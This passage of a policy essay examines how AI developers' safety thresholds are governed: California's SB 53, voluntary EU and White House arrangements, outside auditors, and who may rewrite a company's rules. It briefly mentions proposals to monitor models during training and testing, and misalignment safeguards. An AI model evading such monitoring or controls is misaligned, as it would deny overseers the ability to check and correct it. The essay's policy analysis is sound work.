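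Compute thresholds determine which developers have to take precautions, but do much less to determine which precautions a model needs. The EU relies partly on a voluntary code of practice for that. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part covers risk assessment, safety frameworks, security and incident reports. Developers write those frameworks themselves, so they still have to judge a model's capability, but at a later step.

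### What California makes binding

California's SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company choose most of them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

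If a company classifies a model too leniently, the attorney general can sue, and a judge with no stake in the outcome can then have the last word on what the company's own words required. However, only the attorney general can bring such a case, and the law as passed in 2025 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and it is trivial for the leading developers. The law also excuses a mistaken statement about risk or compliance if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A sincere rationalization about a vague threshold would probably pass that test more easily than a lie would.

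Under SB 53, a company may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. This encourages companies to revise their rules openly rather than quietly exempt themselves. But a company that fears a lawsuit also has a reason to make its next framework vaguer, because a court can't easily find a breach of a rule that depends on a word like "sufficiently". According to Ziosi, California still has to decide how much detail to require in frameworks as it implements the law.

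In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to go further and require monitoring of models while companies train and test them. That would cover cases like OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who thought the new requirements might both reduce real dangers and burden OpenAI's smaller competitors.

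### Reviewers and auditors

Anthropic's current policy provides for outside review, and since April 2026 it has given more power over that review to the trust that helps govern the company, whose members have no financial stake in it. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will produce meaningful oversight. That depends largely on what happens when a reviewer disagrees. A reviewer who publishes her disagreement can embarrass the company, which has some value, but publishing doesn't let her decide the case. Anthropic itself made both of the decisions it announced in November 2026, that it had reached its AI research threshold and that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons.

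The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI before allowing its restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows the restructuring. One requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security, and so to ignore stockholders' financial interests. This formally removes the commercial motive, but the directors still work with executives who have that motive and who prepare much of what the directors read.

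The White House accord of September 29, 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, relies more on outside judges, at least on paper. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates that the companies later accepted. By December 31, 2026, each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

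All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company may also choose its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards for the audit, so it can write those standards knowing who will apply them.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or limit the audit to questions it expects to pass. Desai's firm sells audits of this kind and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the experiment with factories in Gujarat suggests the worry is justified. The accord lets each company hire its own auditor, as the factories did before the experiment.

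Even an independent auditor may struggle with the work. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An auditor can readily check whether a company ran the tests it promised and applied the safeguards it described. She will find it as hard as the company does to tell whether a particular attack was "novel," but she has less reason to prefer one answer.

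Good audits could also reassure companies about their rivals. McClennen argues that people who would cooperate if others did may hold back when they are unsure whether the others are willing to. If everyone had a ring of invisibility and all would be better off if nobody used it, he thinks people who knew one another to be rational would have reason to leave the rings alone, even though they could cheat unseen. AI companies can't be so sure of their rivals. If an auditor could assure Google that OpenAI was applying its thresholds honestly, Google would have less reason to excuse itself from its own.

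Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police one another. Such a body would have conflicts of interest, because rivals might want to delay a competitor's launch, or might go easy on it in the hope of the same treatment.

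### Who can rewrite the rule

An honest judge is little use if the company can change the rule before she applies it.

| Arrangement | Who settles a disputed classification | Can the developer rewrite the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | The European Commission, subject to the courts | No |
| A company's framework under SB 53 | The company, unless the attorney general sues and a court decides | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons |
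| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic, with comments from outside reviewers | Yes, and it keeps a public log |
| White House accord | Each company, with an auditor's findings and a board committee's oversight | Yes, because it writes its own internal standards |

The developer can change every measure of danger in the table except the EU's number, which is also the crudest. It would be a mistake to take all control over capability thresholds away from companies while the people who understand the tests best work there and the thresholds need correcting as often as they have so far. But a company could give up the power to rewrite a rule for the model it is about to release.

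The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the United States Constitution is a provision of this kind. Since 1992 it has delayed any change in the pay of members of Congress until after the next House election. Members can still raise the salary for their seats, but they have to face the voters before collecting it. An AI company could likewise apply a looser threshold only to models it has not yet begun to train, while a stricter threshold would take effect immediately. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have clarified when its misalignment safeguards applied, but it could not have relied on a looser reading for GPT-5.3-Codex unless that was already the fair reading of the old text.

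The company would sometimes have to spend the months it takes to train and release a model following a rule it had good reason to think was mistaken. Someone would also have to decide which revisions make the rules looser. That is easy when a number changes, but harder with a revision like Anthropic's in February 2026, which dropped the promise to pause and added regular public reports on risk.
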